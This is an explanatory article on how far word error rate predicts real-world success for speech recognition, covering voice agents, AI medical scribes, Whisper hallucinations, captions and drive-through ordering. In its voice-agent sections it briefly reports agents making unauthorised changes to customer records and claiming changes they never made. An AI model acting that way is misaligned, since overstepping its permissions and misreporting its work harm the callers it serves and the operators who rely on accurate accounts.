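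Names and numbers are even harder to recognize when the accent is also unfamiliar. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a test of African-accented English, most models had a WER above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands.

### Supplying a list of expected words

The main remedy is to give the recogniser a list of words to expect, such as the names of a company's customers or products. Google, Amazon, AssemblyAI and Deepgram all offer a version of this.

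Huber and Waibel compared two ways of adding a list to Whisper. The copying method checks whether any entry is relevant to the next piece of text and, if so, draws on the best match. The vocabulary method makes each entry an extra item that the model can write in one step, instead of assembling an unfamiliar name from fragments. The vocabulary method gave the larger gains, and the table shows its error rates.

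| Recordings | Other words, no list | Rare words, no list | Rare words, list of the right words | Rare words, right words plus 250 others | Rare words, 250 others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 5.0% | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 52.0% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.6% | 23.3% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 25.7% |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 6.0% | 36.9% | 10.4% | 10.7% | 38.9% |
| Earnings calls | 12.7% | 18.7% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.0% |

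On the YouTube recordings, the list of the right words removed 88% of the errors on rare words, a gain of 0.92 of a nine. Overall WER fell only from 5.8% to 4.9%, a gain of 0.08 of a nine, so a buyer comparing overall scores could easily have missed the improvement.

These gains are close to a best case, because the researchers took the lists from the reference transcripts. A real list will often lack a word that somebody says. On the earnings calls, 250 irrelevant entries raised the overall WER from 13.5% to 16.0%. Most of the errors that irrelevant entries caused were listed words that nobody had spoken. Irrelevant entries affected the copying method less, but its error rate on the YouTube rare words was 16.9% even with a perfect list.

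Newer recognisers built around a language model can take the list in their written instructions. VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on the YouTube rare words was 4.2% when the list held only the right words and 27.9% when it also held 250 others. These models did better on words near the beginning of the list, so reordering it could change the transcript. Huber and Waibel recovered much of the lost accuracy by first using another model to check whether each listed word occurred in the recording, which took one extra query per word.

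False insertions are an old problem with supplied lists. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) traces the problem to early work on the method and notes that Google's documentation warns customers about it. Its preregistered experiment on oral-history recordings found no detectable change in WER from describing the context to the recogniser. This does not rule out a benefit for names, since even a large improvement on names might barely change the average WER.

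A list also works only for values known in advance. A hospital can list its doctors and the drugs it stocks, but it can't list the dose a doctor is about to dictate.

### Exact values on Voice Code Bench

Exact-value accuracy measures these errors directly, as the share of names, numbers, addresses and codes that a transcript gets right. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2 December 2026) announced a test of this accuracy. Besimple AI, which sells speech products, built the test from 300 recordings of English speech in workplace situations, with 1,482 marked values such as phone numbers, file paths and dollar amounts.

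| | Whisper large-v3 | NVIDIA Parakeet v3 |
|---|---|---|
| WER | near 10% | near 10% |
| Values preserved | 87.31% | 78.81% |
| Values lost, out of 1,482 | 188 | 314 |
| Tasks that succeed if each needs one value | 87% | 79% |
| Tasks that succeed if each needs three values | 67% | 49% |

The last row assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of getting three values right is 0.873³ for Whisper and 0.788³ for Parakeet. Errors tend to cluster in the same recordings, so the real success rates are probably somewhat higher. Two models with almost the same WER could still differ by 18 percentage points on an ordinary task such as taking down a name, a phone number and an address.

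Under the same assumption, a system would need to preserve 99.7% of values to succeed on 99% of three-value tasks. Whisper now loses one value in eight and would have to lose only about one in 300, an improvement of nearly 1.6 nines.

A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores the transcripts, crediting any value that a reader could recover, however it is formatted. This avoids penalising harmless differences in notation, but the model will make some mistakes. Besimple also has a commercial interest in showing that WER is not enough. The recordings and scoring code are public, so anyone can rerun the test, but developers can also fit their models to it.

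### Wrong values in voice agents

A voice agent is a program that talks to a caller and changes records on the caller's behalf, for example by rebooking a flight. Many agents are cascades, in which a recogniser transcribes the caller's speech, a language model uses the transcript to decide what to say and which database operations to run, and a speech generator reads out the reply. Others use a single model that takes in sound directly. Either kind can fail by putting a wrong value into a database operation.

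*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents that take in sound directly, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, on 278 customer-service tasks. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. A program with a synthetic voice played the caller, and a task counted as a success only if the agent left the database in the right state and gave the caller the required information.

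GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. Authentication, the step where the agent checks who is calling, was the main bottleneck. The researchers had instructed the agents to ask callers to spell names, emails and account numbers. Agents still got names and emails wrong after callers had spelled them, and could not continue with the task. Spelling stops an agent from mistaking a rare name for a common one, but letters such as "b", "d" and "p" sound alike, particularly over the phone line that the test simulated.

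Two people then examined 91 failed calls and identified the first critical error in each. The table shows two groups of tasks. The voice agents mostly failed the first group even with clear speech, although text models had passed those tasks. The voice agents mostly failed the second group only under realistic conditions.

| First critical error | Failed with clear speech | Failed only under realistic conditions |
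|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | 13 | 16 |
| Agent's recognition of speech | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something, such as a change it never made | 6 | 6 |
| Agent went silent or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller's mistake | 9 | 5 |

Recognition accounts for 26 of the 77 agent errors, about a third, so most of these calls would still have had a critical error even with perfect recognition. A recognition mistake during authentication is especially serious, though, because every later step depends on it.

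*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) compared 12 agents on 213 simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel department and an IT help desk, with five attempts at each. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells help-desk software. The table shows the share of callers each agent authenticated, first over all calls and then over the calls that reached a proper end.

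| Agent | Design | Authenticated, all calls | Authenticated, finished calls | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2.2 + Gemini 3 Flash | Cascade | 89% | 90% | 74% |
| Parakeet 1.1 + Gemma 4 31B | Cascade | 87% | 88% | 64% |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | Cascade | 85% | 94% | 61% |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | Cascade | 83% | 86% | 47% |
| Cohere + Gemma 4 26B | Cascade | 68% | 73% | 34% |
| Ink-Whisper + Haiku 4.5 | Cascade | 65% | 86% | 37% |
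| Whisper + Qwen3.5 27B | Cascade | 60% | 73% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Sound in, separate voice | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| Ultravox | Sound in, separate voice | 84% | 86% | 47% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Sound in and out | 93% | 94% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Sound in and out | 88% | 88% | 47% |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | Sound in and out | 83% | 84% | 35% |

Several cascades failed some authentications because they stopped responding, often after a short reply such as "Yes, that's correct", rather than because of wrong values. This is why the Ink-Whisper agent's score rises from 65% to 86% when only finished calls count. The higher figure probably overstates the agent's performance, since the finished calls may also have been the easier ones.

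Even the best agents failed to authenticate 6% of callers in finished calls, which is about 1.2 nines of reliability on the first step. Many of the other failures came later. GPT-Realtime-mini authenticated 83% of callers but completed only 35% of tasks, so nearly half of all calls failed after authentication.

For the cascades, accuracy on key names, dates and codes had a correlation of 0.93 with task completion. This is suggestive, but it comes from only seven agents, which used different language models. The two agents that used Nova-3 had similar transcription accuracy, but the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%. Scribe got nearly every key value right, while the other recognisers got between 59% and 78%. ElevenLabs, which makes Scribe, also supplied the callers' synthetic voices, which may have made them easier for Scribe to recognise.

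Noise and a French accent together lowered task completion by an average of 19 points for the cascades and by no more than five for the agents that take in and produce sound directly. One possible reason is that a cascade's language model sees only the transcript, so it cannot recheck the audio when the recogniser gets a name wrong. However, the accent condition used only one voice.

Agents also got values wrong when they spoke. GPT-Realtime-1.5 read out a ten-digit medical provider number with only nine digits, a mistake that a caller writing it down would probably not notice.

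### The same tasks in speech and in text

*τ-Voice* compared voice agents with different models working in text, so the gap between them mixes the effect of speech with the effect of the model. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Illinois and Amazon, removed the effect of the model by running one open model, Qwen3-Omni, on the same tasks in speech and in text.

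| Share of runs with the failure | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, number or other value taken from the caller | 32% | 2% |
| Failed database operations | 42% | 26% |
| Repeating the same failed operation | 29% | 18% |

The agent typically chose the right operation and field but entered a wrong value. The database rejected it, and the agent often tried the same thing again until it ran out of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the additional failures in speech are failures of perception. But the rate of failed operations was already 26% in the text runs, more than half the rate in speech, and mishearing can hardly explain those failures.

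A language model can also supply a wrong value when its transcript is good. In *MTVA-Bench*, a study from the voice-technology company Smallest AI, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the caller's words as text instead of audio. Only ten of the 490 scenarios contained deliberately garbled words. Six of the models earned 82% to 89% of the available points for choosing the right operation, but only 65% to 78% for filling in the right values. A company that blames the recogniser for every wrong account number will therefore sometimes fix the wrong component.

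### How well WER predicts success

The most direct measurement comes from *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026), in which a language model had to turn 594 spoken requests into database operations. The model got 82.3% of the operations entirely correct with perfect transcripts, and between 71.9% and 74.9% with transcripts from three recognisers. So roughly two-thirds of the failures with the recognisers' transcripts would have happened even with perfect ones, which is close to the share of agent errors in *τ-Voice* that did not come from recognition.

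Wang and colleagues also introduced errors deliberately, making the same number and type of edits in different places in the same sentence. Changing a number or a negation lowered accuracy by 21.9 to 25.7 percentage points, while control edits lowered it by 1.4 to 2.9. Errors that count the same in WER therefore differed about tenfold in their effect on accuracy.

A measure that accounts for the task should then predict success better than WER does. In *Talk2Agent*, Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 hours of spoken instructions for agents that operate a computer, and measured how much of the information needed for each task survived transcription. This measure's correlation with task completion was 0.246 higher than that of word or character error rate.

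How much WER matters also depends on the task. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in Persian, found that when the task was to carry over the content of the speech, answers got steadily worse as transcription errors increased. On multiple-choice reasoning, the quality of each transcript made little difference. This fits the CHiME-8 result that summaries of office meetings were about equally good at error rates of 11% and 50%.

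### What a language model can repair

Some transcription errors do no harm because the language model reading the transcript infers what the speaker meant. *Agentic-GER* (2026) tested this on long recordings, where a technical term garbled in one place may be clear in another. Language models with access to the whole transcript cut Whisper's error rate on Chinese technical terms from 35.1% to 22.2%, a gain of 0.2 nines. The overall character error rate for the same setup fell by between 9% and 18%. It hardly changed with the other recogniser or in English, although the error rate on technical terms still fell.

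Repairing a transcript can even raise its WER. In *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), one language model's corrections to transcripts of slurred speech brought them closer to the intended meaning and made them work better in later tasks, but raised their WER. A model that rewrites a garbled sentence may choose different words from the speaker's, and each counts as an error.

An agent on a call can also ask the caller again. Nova-3 got at most 78% of the key values right in *EVA-Bench*, yet the agent that combined it with GPT-5.4 authenticated 94% of callers in finished calls. Part of the difference may be that authentication needs only some of those values, but asking again and working around errors probably helped.

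Agents can learn to recover better from misheard values. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni by rewarding each successful database operation, then tested it on *τ-Voice*. The model recovered from a misheard value in 62% of tasks, up from 42% before training, and its overall success rate rose from 24% to 53%. It learned to ask callers to spell their names, to retry with a corrected spelling, and to look up a record by a different detail, although it was not directly rewarded for these tactics. It also made unauthorised changes to records in 10% of tasks, down from 23%. Fan and colleagues do not report how often the model misheard callers on *τ-Voice* before and after training, so better recognition may account for some of the gain.

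These repairs depend on another source of information, such as the rest of the recording, the caller or a database. A wrong account number will usually match no record, so the agent can detect the error and ask again. If a caller asks to transfer fifteen dollars and the transcript has fifty, the amount is still valid, so the agent makes the transfer without asking unless its designers have it confirm every amount.

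## Error rates and human checking in medical notes, captions and voice ordering

In 2016, hospitals were using speech recognition that got about one word in 14 wrong. They could use it because a person corrected each note before a doctor signed it. How many nines of reliability a product needs depends largely on whether someone sees its errors in time to fix them, and that differs greatly between a medical note, a live caption and a drive-through order.

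### Dictated notes at each stage of checking

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in Massachusetts and Colorado. Nuance software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. To count the errors left at each stage, the researchers made their own transcript by replaying each recording at different speeds and checking doubtful passages against the patient's record. Two doctors then judged which errors could affect a patient's care, directly or through something like a billing mistake.

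| Stage | Error rate | Nines | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 7.4% | 1.13 | 468 | 64% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4% | 2.38 | 41 | 15% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3% | 2.53 | 21 | 8% |

The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors, a gain of 1.25 nines, and half of the notes came back within about an hour. At their average pace since 2000, the best systems on Switchboard would take about 40 years to make the same gain.

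The doctors removed only 29% of the errors that reached them, but about half of the clinically significant ones. Some doctors had evidently not read the text closely. Transcriptionists leave a row of question marks where they cannot make out a word, and 16 signed notes still contained one. In three of those, the missing word was clinically significant. The software left the words "as needed" out of one oxycodone prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put them back.

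The true error rates are probably somewhat higher. Two people independently annotated a sample of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the missed errors were trivial. Most of the other notes had only one annotator. The researchers also used the transcriptionist's version as a guide when they made their own transcript, which may have led them to repeat some of its mistakes.

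The errors clustered, as in other transcripts. Signed notes averaged 1.5 errors, but 58% had none. If errors were independent, about 30% would have had none, even allowing for the notes' different lengths. A hospital could not tell in advance which notes were error-free, so somebody still had to read them all.

Hospitals cut back on checking before the software was 99% accurate. Zhou and colleagues report that many moved to systems where doctors dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. They cite an Australian study in which emergency doctors took 18% longer to write notes this way than with a keyboard and mouse, and the notes had 4.3 times as many errors. Signed notes that had gone through a transcriptionist were about as accurate as typed ones, which had 0.45 errors per 100 words in an earlier study by the same group.

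### AI scribes and the doctor's signature

An AI scribe drafts the medical note from the conversation between doctor and patient. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, points out that a scribe has to interpret the conversation as well as transcribe it. The scribe can therefore leave out a symptom, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up, and the error rates of older dictation software are a poor guide to how often it makes these mistakes.

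Scribes save a modest amount of time. The review describes a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments than the trend among the others would predict. The clinicians were not assigned at random, so those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to sign up. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, which analysed about 10,000 emergency visits, scribes saved 73 seconds per patient, or 28%.

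*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports a randomised trial of two commercial scribes, DAX and Nabla. Both improved doctors' scores on a well-being questionnaire, but only DAX is reported to have reduced how much effort they felt their work took. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a moderate reduction in workload, but the studies were generally of low quality and their results varied widely.

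Audits of AI medical scribes disagree about how serious the errors are. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products on primary care conversations. All six left something out, and none was consistently free of errors, but the testers saw no mistakes in names or numbers. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* did find such mistakes, in a test with simulated patients describing their medicines. A scribe that also used video got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, which is about 1.7 nines of accuracy. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth, and the scribe recorded one patient's prawn allergy as no known allergies.

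Some errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic whose AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a line saying that the patient reported no fun. But the scribe also drafted advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient had described a past cancer, and a cardiologist in a hurry might take that advice for part of the history.

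A perfect recogniser would still pass on mistakes made earlier in the conversation. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* simulated appointments in which a human interpreter made 20 errors. Two AI scribes copied 11 and 12 of them into the note. Ten of the 20 errors misreported the patient's words, and one scribe copied eight of these while the other copied all ten.

Published hallucination rates of 1% to 3% look close to two nines, but *Beyond human ears* reports that some studies count only false statements while others include omissions and inconsistencies. Studies also differ in the unit they count. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors marked whether a draft contained any hallucination, so a note with one counted the same as a note with five. Such per-note rates can't be compared directly with Zhou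 and colleagues' errors per word.

Many clinics that adopt an AI scribe have no transcriptionist between the software and the doctor, which leaves only the doctor's review, the check that caught the smaller share of errors in 2016. Having been in the room helps the doctor most if they read the draft straight away, but in Zhou and colleagues' sample the typical note waited almost a day for a signature. Doctors may also read a fluent draft less carefully than a clumsy one. *For the record*, a review written for dentists, reports that reviewers often prefer AI-written notes, although the notes can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

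Doctors who check carefully lose some of the time saved. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a comparison of AI and human scribes over 710 emergency visits, in which the AI's notes were similar in quality for adults and worse for children. Doctors working with the AI typed more of the note themselves and spent longer in that part of the record.

### Invented text that reads like speech

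People checking a transcript catch errors most easily when the text looks wrong. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection built for research on aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those inventions were harmful in some way, for example by describing violence or claiming an authority the speaker did not have. Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses.

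If each clip independently had a 1% risk of containing invented text, a recording of about 70 clips would have an even chance of containing some. The risk for an ordinary meeting is probably lower, because most speakers pause less than people with aphasia do.

Researchers disagree about whether a reviewer would notice invented text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) maintains that people can recognise and filter out most of it. That is plausible for what Whisper writes when nobody is speaking, which is often repeated acknowledgements, a stock phrase from video subtitles or a note of applause. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected the most common of these into a list that software can search for and delete. But if an invented sentence fits the conversation, someone who has only the text can't tell that it was never said. Zhou and colleagues' transcriptionists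 could go back to the audio, but a reader of the finished record usually can't.

Recordings without speech give the clearest measure of invented text, because any word a model writes for them is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same model. The two studies used different sounds, so the gap reflects the difficulty of the recordings and not a change in the model.

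Newer models still do it. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) played several of them a set of noise recordings.

| Model | Noise recordings that produced text |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, after further training | 35.5% |
| FunASR | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% |
| The researchers' own model | 4.5% |

The researchers chose the recordings and built the winning model, so an independent test might well show a smaller lead. Qwen3-ASR had performed well when other researchers inserted silence into ordinary speech, but here it produced words for a quarter of the noise recordings. A model that handles pauses well may still transcribe words in a noisy room where nobody is talking.

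Aparin and colleagues cut Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the network's internal activity while it ran, which slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a cut of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. A silence detector like the one Mansoor and colleagues tested is a simpler fix, but it can also discard whispered speech.

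It is less clear how far the problem has spread. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that a defect in Whisper spreads to other models because developers train them on its transcripts. One of those models, Distil-Whisper, is less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings, so the defect does not always carry over. Many services still run Whisper itself, which the same paper describes as the model in actual use "whatever the leaderboards say".

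### Live captions

Live captions reach the audience before anyone can correct them. The best live recogniser on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026 had a WER of 2.5%, which is five errors a minute at 200 words a minute. A hearing viewer reading captions in a noisy bar may be able to guess the right word from the picture or the little they can hear. A deaf viewer has much less to go on, and the next sentence is on the screen by the time a wrong word has made the last one puzzling.

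Captioners deal with this by having a person prepare the software's input instead of correcting its output. In one method, a trained operator types the words phonetically on a special keyboard. In another, called voice writing or respeaking, the captioner listens to the programme and repeats what everyone says into a recogniser. The recogniser then processes one familiar voice, close to the microphone and in a quiet place. Recognisers make many times more errors on distant, overlapping conversation than on clearly read speech, so respeaking should remove more errors than a better model could, though it relies on the respeaker keeping up.

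Broadcasters also have their own measure, the NER score, which public television in Italy and Switzerland has used. The letters stand for the number of words in the captions (N), editing errors (E) and recognition errors (R).

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

A human assessor grades each error as minor, normal or serious, and each grade has a different weight. If a minor error deducts a quarter of a point and a serious one a full point, captions of 1,000 words with 30 minor errors and ten serious ones would lose 17.5 points. Their NER score would be 98.25%, or 1.76 nines, although 40 of the words are wrong and the plain word accuracy is only 1.40 nines. A broadcaster that reports 98% may therefore have a word error rate well above 2%.

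Grading errors by seriousness addresses a weakness of WER, but it makes scoring slow, expensive and partly subjective, because assessors disagree about what counts as serious.

The more important objection comes from deaf viewers who want captions to give them every word. N counts the words on the screen, not the words spoken. If speakers say 1,000 words and the captions show 800 of them correctly, the WER is 20%, but the NER score could be close to 100% if the assessor decides that the missing 200 did not matter. The viewer cannot judge whether they mattered. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires captioning as an aid for people who can't hear, but a summary of that kind gives a deaf viewer less than the hearing audience gets.

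### Drive-through and telephone orders

McDonald's began putting an IBM drive-through voice-ordering system into restaurants in 2021, and more than 100 eventually had it. In June 2024 it told franchisees that it would switch the system off by 26 July, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Customers had posted videos of wrong orders, and ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes scores of complaints. The same article reports a company's claim of 97% accuracy for a pilot at Popeyes in the UK, so results already varied between chains.

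The best independent figures come from the research company Intouch Insight, which sends shoppers to place orders without telling the staff. In June and July 2026, its shoppers made 120 visits to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that were reported to have voice ordering. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) compares these visits with its main survey of 13 chains.

| Year | Correct orders, AI restaurants | Correct orders, main survey |
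|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95% | 89% |
| 2025 | 82.5% | 86.9% |
| 2026 | 90.8% | 89.3% |

The 2024 figure, from an earlier Intouch Insight edition, is not comparable with the later ones because it covers visits where shoppers only believed they were talking to software. Between 2025 and 2026, the error rate at AI restaurants fell from 17.5% to 9.2%, a gain of 0.28 of a nine in one year. Those rates are based on 21 wrong orders in 2025 and 11 in 2026, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

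These error rates also include mistakes the software didn't make. The 90.8% corresponds to 109 of the 120 visits, but the software took some or all of the order on only 92 of the 120, so the figure apparently includes 28 visits where staff took the whole order. It also includes mistakes in the kitchen. In the survey, orders at the 13 chains, mostly taken by people, were wrong about one time in ten, so a system with one nine of reliability per order (90% correct) is already as good as the usual service.

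Getting 90% of orders right, or one nine, requires higher accuracy on each item. If an order has five items and the system gets each right 98% of the time, independently, about 90% of orders will be entirely right. Customers can catch some errors, since 85% of visits in the main survey included an on-screen confirmation or a read-back. Nearly three in ten shoppers at restaurants with AI ordering had to repeat part of the order.

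Staff are the other safety net, and the published figures for how often they step in conflict.

| Source of the figure | Restaurants | Orders the AI finished alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intouch Insight, 2025 | Bojangles, Taco Bell, Wendy's | 78% |
| Intouch Insight, 2026 | Burger King, Taco Bell, Wendy's | 77 of 120 visits (64%), or 84% of those it began |
| QSR Magazine, 2026 | Burger King, Taco Bell, Wendy's | 40%, double the year before |

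The first row comes from The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*, and the last from PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half*. The 40% figure comes from mystery shoppers at the same three chains, so it probably uses a stricter definition of finishing an order without staff. Either way, staff still took part in a large share of orders.

Averages also hide big differences between chains. In the 2025 test, staff stepped in on 3% of orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. The article emphasises this gap in favour of Hi Auto, the company behind the Bojangles system. The percentages are consistent with 40 visits to each chain, in which case the 3% would be a single order. The gap is too wide to be chance, but the true Bojangles rate could easily be three times as high.

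At Checkers & Rally's, a burger chain whose voice ordering system took more than 11 million orders in 2026, handoffs to staff fell by half, a gain of 0.3 of a nine. The best systems on Switchboard took about ten years to halve their errors. A chain can halve its handoffs without improving recognition, for instance by rewording a question or changing how the menu handles a common request, so this pace is better evidence of progress in products than in speech models.

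Some voice ordering failures have nothing to do with speech recognition. Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI* reports that in August 2025 a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water and the system broke down. The software may have heard every word correctly and lacked only a rule to reject implausible quantities. When customers order by phone, there may be no employee listening. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) describes a Cornell professor who ordered one pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese, from an AI assistant that kept treating the order as two pizzas despite his repeated corrections. He drove to the restaurant, where staff explained that the system had a bug.

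The chains have continued to pursue voice ordering. Taco Bell's system is in over 890 restaurants across 38 states (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). McDonald's is testing a replacement called Archy, which it says is accurate more than 90% of the time. If that figure refers to whole orders, it is roughly the accuracy Intouch's shoppers get from human staff.

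Other chains are holding back for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Burger King has limited its test to 50 to 70 restaurants and is adding a way to ask for a person, because some customers drive off when software answers, according to Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*. Chick-fil-A has ruled out the technology at the speaker because it wants a person to greet customers. In a survey reported in Dagens PS's *Snabbmatskedjorna satsar allt på AI, kunderna vill fortfarande ha en människa*, about 80% of consumers preferred a human order-taker. Another survey, on customer service generally, found a similar share, which has stayed level while the technology improved.

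### Andrew Ng's 99%

In the mid-2010s, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, was the best-known advocate of the idea that use of speech recognition would jump at a particular accuracy. He told a trade fair in Sydney that the technology was about 95% accurate and that people seldom used it because getting one word in 20 wrong was so annoying. He predicted that everyone in the room would start using it all the time as accuracy rose towards 99% and 99.9%, and called 99% "a game changer", according to CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*. Business Standard reported that Baidu adopted 99% as its goal.

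A rough calculation shows why that step might matter. Suppose an ordinary typist takes 1.5 seconds to type a word, 0.4 to say it, 0.25 to read it over and ten to fix an error. These numbers are invented but plausible. With a word error rate of e, dictating, checking and correcting takes 0.65 + 10e seconds per word.

| Word error rate | Seconds per word | Time saved against typing |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 1.50 | none |
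| 5% | 1.15 | 23% |
| 1% | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.66 | 56% |
| 0.1%, without reading it over | 0.40 | 73% |

On these assumptions, going from 95% to 99% accuracy more than doubles the saving, which supports Ng. The next nine, 99.9%, adds only six points unless users trust the text enough to stop reading it. Whether they do depends on how much harm an error could cause as well as how often errors occur. At a 0.1% error rate, about 40% of 500-word medical notes would contain an error if errors were independent, so a doctor would still have to read them, but someone texting a friend probably wouldn't check the message. The Australian emergency doctors, who lost time by dictating, may not have reached the break-even point.

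The adoption record shows no jump at 99% accuracy. Hospitals adopted dictation at about 93%, with transcriptionists checking the text, and drive-throughs adopted voice ordering while one order in ten was still wrong. In the comparison of clinicians at five institutions, about a fifth had taken up an AI scribe. AI scribes spread because they could write the note, which older dictation software could not have done however accurately it recognized words.

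This is a weak test of what Ng meant, since he was talking about people dictating to their own devices without help. That kind of dictation has also not reached the accuracy he asked for. The best system that Mansoor and colleagues tested got one word in 26 wrong even in a quiet room, whereas Ng's example was sending a text message while driving home in a noisy car.
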